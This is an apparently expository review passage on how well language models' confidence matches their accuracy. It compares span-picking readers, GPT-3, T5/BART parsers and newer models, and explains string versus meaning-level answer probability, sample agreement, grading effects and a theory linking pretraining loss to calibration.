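Most of the error was overconfidence, so each system's average confidence was probably close to its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, the reader model's average confidence was about 66% on Natural Questions and 69% on HotpotQA, so it did not fall even though accuracy dropped by more than 12 points. GPT-3's length-normalised confidence was at least 70% on TriviaQA and at most 55% on HotpotQA, so it did fall on the harder questions, but by far less than the 44-point drop in accuracy. GPT-3's very low ECE on TriviaQA may be partly luck, because it was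 fairly confident on every dataset and happened to be right often on that one.

Si and colleagues also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the score does not depend on how researchers group the answers. On Natural Questions, the reader scored 33.5 (multiplied by 100). It would have scored 23.1 if it had given every answer a confidence of 36.1%, its overall accuracy. GPT-3 scored 23.3 with length-normalised confidence, only slightly better than the 24.1 it would have scored with a constant confidence. Its score with sample agreement was 20.1.

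GPT-3 also ranked its answers by confidence better than the reader did. On the most confident 10% of Natural Questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 83.1% with length-normalised confidence and 77.0% with sample agreement, compared with 60.1% for the reader. On the most confident 50%, sample agreement did better than length-normalised confidence, with 62.0% accuracy compared with 58.8%. Sample agreement may have done worse on the top 10% because it used only ten samples and could not rank the many questions on which all ten agreed.

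The comparison leaves several important differences uncontrolled:

- **Size and training.** GPT-3 was far larger than the reader and had learned from much more text. The reader had trained on thousands of labelled questions, while GPT-3 normally saw 16.
- **Retrieval.** The reader could go wrong because the search failed. GPT-3 could not, but it had no text to consult.
- **Repair.** The researchers compared confidences without temperature scaling. The reader's accuracy and ECE on Natural Questions are the same as those of a reader trained with label smoothing in *Re-Examining Calibration*. Temperature scaling reduced that reader's ECE from 29.4 points to 5.6, lower than any of GPT-3's unscaled results on these questions.
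- **Prompt.** On Natural Questions, GPT-3's ECE was 11.7 points with two examples, 24.4 with eight and 13.4 with 64. This range is wider than the 10.5-point gap between the reader and GPT-3 with 16 examples, although GPT-3 stayed ahead throughout.

Exact match may also have treated the two systems differently. The reader copies its answers from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the reference answers in Natural Questions, so its wording is more likely to match. A generator may give a correct answer in other words and be marked wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measured the effect of this rule on newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across 15 model-dataset combinations, exact match lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. If confidence stays the same, this makes an overconfident model look about 11 points more overconfident. Exact match would therefore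 have exaggerated GPT-3's ECE more than the reader's, so it can't explain why GPT-3 did better.

### T5 and BART writing programs

The same generators can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In *Calibrated Interpretation* (2023), Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme studied semantic parsing, in which a model translates a request into a program. Two of their datasets, SMCalFlow and TreeDST, contain requests for a digital assistant to do tasks such as booking a flight. The other two, Spider and CoSQL, contain questions that the model turns into SQL database queries.

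They fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and two of BART on all four datasets. Jiang and colleagues had found both model families poorly calibrated on question answering. For SQL they added Code-T5, and for the assistant requests they added MISO, which predicts a program's structure as a graph. On SMCalFlow they also tested four CodeGen models, with up to 16 billion parameters, giving them only five examples in the prompt.

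The main score is the highest probability the model assigns to any next program token, given the correct program up to that point. If a program token consists of several pieces, the score uses the least probable piece. By this measure, all the fine-tuned models were fairly well calibrated on assistant requests but substantially overconfident on SQL. T5-small had an ECE of 1.27 points on SMCalFlow (assistant requests) and 7.64 on Spider (SQL).

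The SQL datasets are much smaller, so the researchers trained another T5-small on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, the number available for Spider. Its ECE was higher, at 2.40 points, so the amount of data explains only a small part of the difference.

Input difficulty seems to matter more. The researchers used a small separate language model to measure how unusual each request was. On SMCalFlow, accuracy and confidence both fell as requests became more unusual. On Spider, accuracy fell somewhat while confidence rose. T5-large's ECE was about twice as high on the hardest SQL programs as on the easy ones.

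Low error on single tokens does not guarantee that a model's confidence in a whole program is accurate. If each token in a 20-token program has a 99% chance of being right when all earlier tokens are right, the whole program has only an 82% chance of being right. The researchers therefore also scored complete programs that the models wrote without help, using either the lowest or the average token probability in each program.

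| Model on SMCalFlow | ECE, lowest token probability | ECE, average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 8.3 | 18.0 |
| BART-large | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| MISO | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Averaging hides a single doubtful token among many easy ones, such as brackets. GPT-3's length-normalised confidence is also a kind of average and may be too high for the same reason. The probability of the whole program would be a more natural choice than either score in the table, since the test on SMCalFlow accepts only one exact program, but Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme did not report it.

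Exact match was also a problem for SQL, where it can mark a program wrong for using single instead of double quotation marks. When the researchers instead ran T5-base's programs and checked the results, the model looked less overconfident, but its confidence was still too high in every group.

### Comparisons that hold more fixed

These studies contradict the general claim that classifiers are calibrated and generators are not. The BERT reader used a softmax over a list, as BERT did in Desai and Durrett's tests, and was badly calibrated even on familiar questions. T5 and BART wrote their answers token by token and were well calibrated on some tasks. The studies don't establish the opposite claim either, because the GPT-3 comparison mixes the effect of generation with those of size and retrieval, and the semantic parsing study had no classifier.

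To isolate how writing an answer affects calibration, researchers would need to train a generator and a span-picker of similar size on the same questions, give both the same passages and compare their ECEs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Saukkoriipi and colleagues came close, since their models were about equally accurate whether they wrote answers or chose from a list, but the study measured calibration only for the list choices.

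The closest controlled comparison is on text classification. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model from scratch on the same nine datasets, so differences in pretraining could not affect the result. One was a BERT-style encoder with an output layer for the labels. Another was a GPT-style generator, which scored each label by the probability it gave to the whole text with that label placed first. A third learned to fill in masked words, including the label.

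Their main calibration results are for 12-layer models on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews, each rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The encoder was well calibrated with any amount of training data, while the model that filled in masked words needed a lot of data to match it. This supports the view that training directly on labels helps calibration.

However, scoring a whole text under each label differs from answering a question. If each of 50 tokens is 10% more probable under one of two labels, the whole text is 117 times more probable under that label, and the model's confidence in it becomes 99%. Small errors in the same direction could therefore make such a model extremely overconfident. Kasa and colleagues also tested a version that writes the label after the text, which is closer to answering a question. With little training data, this version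 was worse calibrated than the label-first version on seven of the nine datasets.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses the same model in two ways, which avoids differences between networks. The model either states its confidence in writing or acts as a classifier, judging whether an answer is true, with P(True) as the confidence. A normalised form of P(True) was better calibrated than the stated confidence for four of the five models. For Qwen 2.5-3B it was slightly worse, with an ECE of 25.7 points at the best temperature, compared with 24.7 for the stated confidence. These results compare P(True) with a confidence stated in words, not with the probability of a written answer.

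## The probability of a wording and the probability of an answer

The main argument that generators are at a disadvantage starts from the fact that there are many ways to word the same answer. It has four steps:

1. A generator gives its probabilities to strings, meaning exact sequences of tokens.
2. Whether an answer is right depends on its meaning.
3. One meaning usually has many possible strings.
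4. The strings for one answer therefore share its probability, and each can have a low string probability even if the model is almost certain of the answer.

A classifier avoids the problem because its list contains each label only once.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argued in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that token probabilities represent uncertainty about how to express a claim rather than about the claim itself, so every paraphrase of a claim may have a low probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the effect in *Surface Form Competition*, using "computer" and "PC" as an example. Because the total probability is limited, giving more to one word leaves less for the other. This can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. If "PC" is on a list of options and "computer" is not, the model may choose a wrong option because most of the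 probability for the right one went to the missing synonym.

In one multiple-choice question used by Jiang and colleagues, a passage describes Addison, who practises for a driving test for months, feels ready and takes it. The question asks how one would describe Addison, and the options are "excited", "careless" and "devoted". The model gave the right answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. Replacing that word with "dedicated" raised the probability to 0.94, while "dedication" raised it to 0.39 and "commitment" to 0.11.

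These four values add up to 1.48, so they can't be the string probabilities of four different answers to one prompt. Perhaps the researchers normalised each wording separately against the two wrong options. In that case, "dedicated" would be about 376 times as probable as "devoted", and adding up the probabilities of all four wordings would give the right answer a confidence of about 94%.

### Three confidences for one answer

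The **answer probability** is the total probability of all the strings that express the same answer:

P(m | q) = Σ P(s | q), summed over every string s that means m

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 30% as the first token, "It's" 50% and "Rome" 15%. After "It's", it gives "Paris" a probability of 90% as the next token. For simplicity, assume that "It's" is a single token and that the model always stops after naming a city. The string probability of "It's Paris" is then 0.50 × 0.90, or 45%.

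| Wording | String probability | Length-normalised score | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| "It's Paris" | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| "Rome" | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the model gets about 75% of such questions right, its answer probability is well calibrated. Its string probability makes it look underconfident by 45 points when it writes "Paris" and by 30 points when it writes "It's Paris", although both mean the same thing.

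The length-normalised score of 67% is not the probability of any event. The model writes only one complete string in response to a prompt, so the probabilities of the three strings cannot add up to more than 100%, but their scores add up to 112%.

The score also depends on tokens that have little to do with the answer. Suppose the model gives the six-token string "The capital of France is Lyon" a probability of 1%. Its length-normalised score is 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, which is higher than the score for "Paris" alone. The words "of France is" raise the average because they are almost certain once the model has written "The capital".

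### How much the argument explains

The different wordings of an answer share its probability, so the probability of any one wording can't be higher than the probability of the answer. If the answer probability is calibrated, the probability of a single wording should therefore be underconfident. Jiang and colleagues instead found that their models were overconfident, with most confidences close to zero or 100%.

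The researchers used candidate-normalised probabilities, which complicates the prediction. If the listed wording of every option has a tenth of that option's answer probability, the tenths cancel, and the confidences are the same as if the researchers had counted every wording. Competition between wordings changes the confidences only when it affects the options unequally, and it can then make them too high or too low. Suppose the answer probabilities of two options are 60% and 40%. If their listed wordings have a tenth of the first probability and half of the second, the string probabilities are 6% and 20%. After normalisation, the second option becomes the model's top answer with a confidence of 77%, although its answer probability is 40%.

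Unequal competition could therefore have caused some of the overconfidence in Jiang's test. In that case, adding up the probabilities of five paraphrases of each option should have helped a lot, but on MMLU it lowered the ECE far less than temperature scaling did. This suggests that extreme confidences were a bigger problem than competition between wordings, though it isn't a full test of the argument because five machine-made paraphrases cover only some of the possible wordings.

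The argument applies least to answers with few plausible wordings, such as names, dates and numbers. Short answers can still be affected, since "devoted" and "dedicated" are single words that compete with each other. But GPT-2's answers to search queries were mostly names, and the examples in its prompt encouraged it to give short answers without an introduction. GPT-2 seems to have been underconfident by about 14 points on its 30 most confident answers, which is consistent with the argument. Some of the probability for "Charles Darwin", for instance, may have gone to "Darwin". Even if competition between wordings caused the entire gap, the effect was much smaller than in the invented example about Paris.

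The argument also concerns a way of scoring answers, not a defect in generators. In the Paris example, the model's probabilities are enough to calculate a confidence of 75%, but a researcher has to find the strings that mean "Paris" and add up their probabilities.

### Estimating answer probability by sampling

An answer can be worded in too many ways to list, but researchers can estimate its probability by sampling the model repeatedly, grouping the samples by meaning, and calculating the share that gives that answer. If the model writes "Paris" in 6 of 20 samples and "It's Paris" in 9, the estimate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. This works only if the samples are grouped correctly and drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities.

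*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives further reasons to prefer sampling. The software that runs a model often changes the token probabilities during generation, for example by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, so the string probability may not reflect how often users would see an answer. Many systems also extract the final answer from a longer text. Calculating that answer's probability exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, which is impractical.

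They tested this with PaLM, a Google language model. They gave it four solved examples and a question, then took ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. Its confidence was the share of these samples that matched the answer it gave when it always picked the most probable token. For Natural Questions, they used only questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
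|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51.7% | string probability | 14.1 | 84.3% |
| | | sample agreement | 10.3 | 83.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.5% | string probability | 20.5 | 82.6% |
| | | sample agreement | 5.2 | 84.4% |

Sample agreement was much better calibrated on TriviaQA, meaning that its values were closer to the actual accuracy. However, it ranked answers only slightly better there and slightly worse on Natural Questions.

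Competition between wordings probably explains little of this advantage. Cole and colleagues compared the samples by exact match, ignoring only capital letters and punctuation, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" would have counted as different answers. They also tried using a BERT-based model to identify equivalent answers, but this did not meaningfully improve calibration. The solved examples had presumably taught PaLM to answer in a short, standard form.

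The temperature may have mattered more. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the token probabilities and rescales them, so probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. Samples taken this way agree more often than samples drawn from the model's original probabilities would, which raises the confidence.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed in *Semantic Uncertainty*, also groups samples by meaning, but it measures how uncertain the model is about the question as a whole:

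H = −Σ P(m | q) × ln P(m | q), summed over the different meanings m

If the remaining 10% of the probability in the Paris example is treated as one other answer, the entropy is 1.24 over the four strings but only 0.73 over the three meanings. The difference comes entirely from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Semantic entropy can rank questions by how uncertain the model is, but it is not a percentage, so researchers must convert it before comparing it with accuracy.

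### Commercial models after grouping by meaning

If competition between wordings were the main problem, grouping answers by meaning should solve it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on five commercial models in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, using a method called Sem-ECE. They sampled 50 answers to each question, used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning, and graded them against reference answers. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and that group's share of the samples is the confidence.

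Using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share of the samples makes the confidence too high. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In ten samples, one answer will usually be ahead by chance, and the more common answer will make up 62% of the samples on average. With 50 samples, the average is still about 56%.

The researchers therefore added a held-out version. They chose the answer using 25 samples, measured its share among the other 25, and averaged the result over ten random splits. For the two equally likely answers, this gives 50% on average. When one answer is slightly more likely, the held-out version has the opposite bias, because the first 25 samples may select an answer that isn't the model's most likely one.

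The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert-level questions in many subjects) and PopQA (questions, many of them about obscure people and things). The table gives accuracy and held-out ECE.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | HLE accuracy | HLE ECE | PopQA accuracy | PopQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 17.9 | 10.1% | 45.2 | 39.9% | 26.1 |
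| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 34.5 | 20.5% | 44.0 | 50.5% | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 17.2 | 15.1% | 52.3 | 50.8% | 30.7 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 22.9% | 34.9 | 6.9% | 58.4 | 40.9% | 30.2 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 51.2 | 5.3% | 67.5 | 38.9% | 47.4 |

The ECE was between 17 and 68 points even though the researchers had grouped the answers by meaning. On SimpleQA, 83.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples were in the largest group on average, but the model was right on only 48.2% of the questions, so it often repeated the same wrong answer.

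Competition between wordings can't explain this overconfidence, since grouping the wordings removes that competition. Splitting an answer's probability among several strings might make an overconfident model look better calibrated, because it lowers the confidence. The tests are deliberately hard, however, so the same models may be less overconfident on everyday questions.

The held-out version lowered the ECE in all 15 combinations of model and test, but only by 0.6 to 2.0 points. A lower ECE estimate is not necessarily more accurate, because anything that reduces an overconfident model's confidence also tends to reduce its ECE. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that the held-out ECE is closer to the true value when the two most likely answers are nearly tied, which with 50 samples means a gap below about 9 points. When the gap is somewhat larger, the held-out ECE can be too low by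 more than the other version is too high.

The researchers also had the models state their confidence as a percentage. The held-out ECE was lower than the ECE of these stated confidences in 12 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA and Mistral Large on PopQA. On SimpleQA, Claude's stated confidence had an ECE of 20.3 points, compared with 34.5 for held-out agreement among its repeated answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers counted a response as 100% confident when they could not extract a percentage from it.

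### Long scientific answers

The difference between string probability and answer probability is greatest when the response includes pages of reasoning. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared four confidence methods on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

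For a response of 2,403 tokens, the product of the token probabilities is almost useless as a measure of confidence in the answer. If each token has a probability of 99%, the whole string has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, and even at 99.9% per token it is only 9%. Most of those tokens concern how to phrase the reasoning, and two responses can reach the same answer with hardly any sentences in common.

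Müller and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability, a method designed to reduce this problem. For each token, it groups the likely alternatives into those that preserve the meaning and those that contradict it, so a choice between synonyms should not lower the confidence. But the method still multiplies the token confidences, and the products fell towards zero whether or not the answers were right.

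The researchers measured answer consistency by taking ten responses to each prompt. For arithmetic, they used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each response, then grouped responses with the same number. For multiple-choice questions, they asked the model to consider each option in a separate prompt, then used a follow-up prompt to record whether the model had judged the option correct. They found that confidence measured this way was well calibrated across model families and question types. P(True), by contrast, was close to 100% for many models and did not correlate meaningfully with whether the answer was right.

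Part of the evidence for calibration is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the groups in a reliability diagram. A high correlation doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because the correlation would be perfect even if accuracy were always half the confidence. The reliability diagrams are better evidence.

Agreement was well calibrated in this test but badly overconfident on SimpleQA, HLE and PopQA. The studies used different models and questions, so there is no single explanation for the difference. One possibility is that mistakes in a long calculation lead to many different wrong numbers, so wrong answers seldom agree, but a model that has learned a false fact, or always makes the same guess about an obscure person, will repeat that answer in every sample. Müller and colleagues mention repeated errors as one condition under which answer consistency fails.

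Grouping was also easier for long scientific answers than it would be for most open questions, because it only required checking whether two final numbers were equal or whether an option was correct. Deciding whether two free-form explanations mean the same thing is harder.

### Several right answers and several possible questions

Answer probability can be misleading when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a user asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. In 20 samples, a model correctly answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, and gives a wrong answer twice. Although 90% of the samples are right, sample agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 30% and ibuprofen 60%.

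A generative model divides probability among wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris." It also divides probability among answers with different meanings, such as acetaminophen and ibuprofen, even when a question accepts either. Grouping wordings by meaning solves the first problem but not the second.

To measure the effect, the researchers built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six right answers. The questions follow templates such as "name one person who received this award between these two years", where a wider range of years allows more answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, averaged over six subject areas.

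| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Average sample agreement | Agreement minus accuracy | Average P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | +3.3 points | 79.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | −6.5 points | 79.0% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | −19.7 points | 76.8% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | −25.8 points | 75.4% |

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, accuracy rose by about 14 points and agreement fell by about 15. The model went from slightly overconfident to 26 points underconfident. P(True) changed much less because the model judges one proposed answer at a time, and another right answer does not make that one wrong. However, P(True) was far too high throughout.

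Agreement fell by only 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's ability to produce more of the right answers, which it alternates between. Someone who compared the two models only by sample agreement could mistake the larger model's wider range of right answers for greater uncertainty.

They also proposed a score that adds up the string probabilities of all the sampled responses, whatever their meaning. On a mixture of questions with one to six right answers, it had an AUROC of 76.7%, compared with 75.3% for sample agreement. The researchers call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The score applies to the question as a whole, so it can't distinguish a right sample from a wrong one.

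A question may also have several answers because it is unclear. According to Cole and colleagues, earlier research found that more than half of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions are underspecified. For example, the answer to where "the new Fallout game" takes place depends on which game the person means. They split the probability of an answer into two parts:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over every possible interpretation d

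Suppose a question has two equally likely interpretations with different answers, and the model is 90% sure of the answer under each. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. This probability is low mainly because the model is unsure what the question means. If the person said which interpretation they meant, the probability of the corresponding answer would rise to 90%.

For ambiguous questions, they had the model write out an interpretation before each answer, then counted how often it gave the same final answer. They report that sampling improved calibration more on these questions than on relatively unambiguous ones. Identifying the ambiguous questions was still hard. The best method was right 58% of the time, while calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time. Low agreement among the answers therefore indicates uncertainty, but a system can't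 easily tell whether to look up the answer or ask the user what they meant.

### Does confidence follow the wording or the meaning?

A good confidence estimate should stay the same when only the wording of an answer changes, and should usually change when the meaning does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods for both properties on 11 models and four sets of questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o identify which ones meant the same thing.

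Their stability measure is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences within the largest group of equivalent answers, so it is 1 if those answers all have the same confidence. Their sensitivity measure is based on how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. It is 0 if changing the meaning makes no additional difference to the confidence.

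| Method | Stability, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | Stability, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(IK) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sequence likelihood, which the researchers calculated from the answer's token probabilities, was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of only 6 to 8 points among equivalent answers. This is weak evidence against the argument from wordings, because the prompts told the models to give only the answer, which left little chance for probability to be split between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The result shows that a strict prompt can limit the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem would be small in ordinary conversation.

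Low sensitivity was the more common failure. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether the model can answer a question. The classifier uses only the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence. It still had an ECE of 8 points and an AUROC of 82% on PopQA.

Xia and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation. A confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty, and not on the answer, had an ECE of 1 point and an AUROC of 83%. Such a score could help a system decide which questions to answer, but not whether to answer "Paris" or "Rome" to the same question. The researchers did not test sample agreement because their measures already require several samples for each question.

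### How grading changes measured calibration

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so errors in grading can look like errors in confidence. Exact match rejects right answers that differ from the reference wording. A language model used as a judge can recognise other wordings, but it may also accept wrong answers. If a is the true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the grader rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

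measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

The table shows this formula applied to two invented graders. The strict one rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, similar to the effect of exact match in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. The lenient one rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Measured by the strict grader | Measured by the lenient grader |
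|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 62.8% |
| 90% | 72.0% | 89.2% |

A model with a true accuracy of 90% and an average confidence of 90% would look overconfident by 18 points under the strict grader. A model with a true accuracy of 10% and an average confidence of 10% would look underconfident by almost 9 points under the lenient one. Exact match therefore distorts measured calibration most when a model is usually right, and a lenient judge distorts it most when the model is usually wrong. Both graders' error rates can also vary between answers. For example, if a model is more confident in long answers and exact match wrongly rejects more of those, the distortion will be greatest in the high-confidence groups.

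The grading rule also affects whether string probability is an appropriate confidence. Under exact match, an answer is right only if it has the same wording as the reference, so the probability of one exact wording can be a sensible confidence. If the grader accepts other wordings too, that probability no longer matches what is being graded, as with the 30% for "Paris" when 75% of the model's answers mean Paris.

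With sample agreement, the researcher has to judge meaning twice, once to group the samples and once to grade the answer. Confidence falls if the judge separates two wordings of the same answer and rises if it merges two different answers. Wang and colleagues grouped the samples with GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models they tested, and Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o as both a judge and a tested model. A judge that tends to make the same factual errors as the tested model may be more likely to misinterpret that model's answers.

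Müller and colleagues tested only multiple-choice and arithmetic questions because these have unambiguous right answers. They argue that if a model graded free-form answers, it would be impossible to separate errors in the tested model's confidence from errors in the grading. Their good results for answer consistency may therefore not extend to questions whose answers vary most in wording.

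## When training makes a generator's answers calibrated

Researchers can group a generator's answers by meaning, but pretraining only lowers the cross-entropy loss on individual tokens. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a theory of why this can still calibrate whole answers. In their theory, calibration depends largely on how well the model can predict its own answer before writing it.

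### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

Training with cross-entropy pushes a generator's token probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, just as it pushes a classifier's label probabilities towards the label frequencies in its training data. This is because the loss is lowest when each token's probability matches how often it follows that kind of context. These frequencies may not reflect the truth. If a fifth of the sentences naming Australia's capital wrongly said Sydney, the loss would be lowest when the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 20%.

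The losses on an answer's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole string. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore reproduce the true distribution of strings, and its probabilities would remain calibrated however the strings were grouped by meaning. Real models do not reach this minimum, and their answers can be miscalibrated even when their token probabilities are calibrated.

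For example, suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and every answer is ten tokens long. The model always gives its top next token a probability of 80%. That token is right every time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones, so the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated overall. But the model gives its top answer, as a whole string, a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That answer is right about 50% of the time, because it is right on all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones.

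### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Nakkiran and colleagues use a function that assigns each string a meaning. The model's confidence is the total probability it gives to answers with the most likely meaning. The model is calibrated if that meaning is correct as often as the confidence implies.

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one meaning on each of a group of questions, but that meaning is correct on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by reducing that meaning's probability to 60% on all those questions. The table shows the change for one invented question, where the model's most likely answer meaning is Paris.

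| String | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 28% | 24% |
| "It's Paris" | 42% | 36% |
| "Rome" | 22% | 29.3% |
| "It's Rome" | 8% | 10.7% |

Lowering the probability of the favoured meaning from 0.70 to 0.60 raises the loss by ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where that meaning is right. It lowers the loss by ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.288, on the other 40%. The average loss therefore falls by 0.023 per question.

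In general, this change multiplies the probability of every string with the top meaning by e^τ and then rescales the probabilities of all strings so that they add up to one. The number τ can differ between confidence levels but must be the same for all questions at one level. In the example, e^τ is about 0.64.

The first theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no change of this kind would lower its average loss. As with single tokens, this is because the loss at each confidence level is lowest when the probability of the top meaning equals the share of questions on which that meaning is correct. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping strings. The researchers also prove a version for models that are only approximately calibrated.

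### Making the change one token at a time

The theorem does not show that training will find the improvement. A classifier could lower the probability of the label "Paris" directly, but a generator has to adjust its next-token probabilities so that all the strings meaning Paris become less likely by the same factor.

Let g(t) be the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning if the model writes token t next. It follows from the definition of the change that

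new P(t) ∝ P(t) × [1 − g(t) + e^τ × g(t)]

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. In the example, the first token is "Paris" with a probability of 28%, "It's" with 50% or "Rome" with 22%. The values of g are 100% for "Paris", 84% for "It's" and zero for "Rome". The formula changes the three probabilities to 24%, 46.7% and 29.3%. "It's" becomes less likely because it usually leads to "Paris".

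This adjustment requires estimates of how likely the model's answer is to mean Paris, both before it writes anything and after each token. It does not require information about whether Paris is correct. The second theorem shows that a small circuit could compute the new token probabilities from the old ones and these estimates. The change is therefore simple for a model that can predict how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

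### Proof and conjecture

The full argument has three steps, and only the last has a complete proof:

1. **If a model can predict the distribution of its own answers, it can easily learn the change.** The second theorem proves that the change is easy to compute, but a computation can be simple and still be hard to learn.
2. **Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused.** This is an assumption. As partial support, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues (2024) about finding the lowest-loss network in a family of networks slightly larger than those needed to represent the changes.
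3. **If no such improvement remains, the model is calibrated over meanings.** The first theorem proves this.

The prediction covers only the confidence in the most likely meaning. The researchers do not expect the probabilities of all the other meanings to be calibrated, because models would have to learn far too many different changes.

Strictly, the theory also requires the test questions to come from the training distribution. Models aren't pretrained only on trivia questions, but the researchers argue that pretraining data is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on many such tests. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The training text often contains wrong answers to these questions, so a model could match the text well and still be badly calibrated against the truth. This may not always happen, since Kadavath and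 colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters.

### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems
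- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition mathematics
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers took 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They grouped the mathematics answers mostly by comparing final results. For the other questions, another language model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the answers and grouped them by meaning. The model's confidence was the share of samples in the largest group. The researchers measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that uses overlapping ranges of confidence instead of separate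 ones.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were not better calibrated, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated with option letters.

Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as short ones. The same answer can be worded in many more ways as a sentence, so this is good evidence that a generator can be calibrated over meanings even when the probability of any one wording is small.

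The researchers used the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share, as in the simpler version of Sem-ECE. This biases the measured share upward, but the bias is unlikely to explain the good results unless it happened to offset a similar amount of underconfidence.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model can often predict what it will say when it answers directly, but it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before it starts. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration in the second case.

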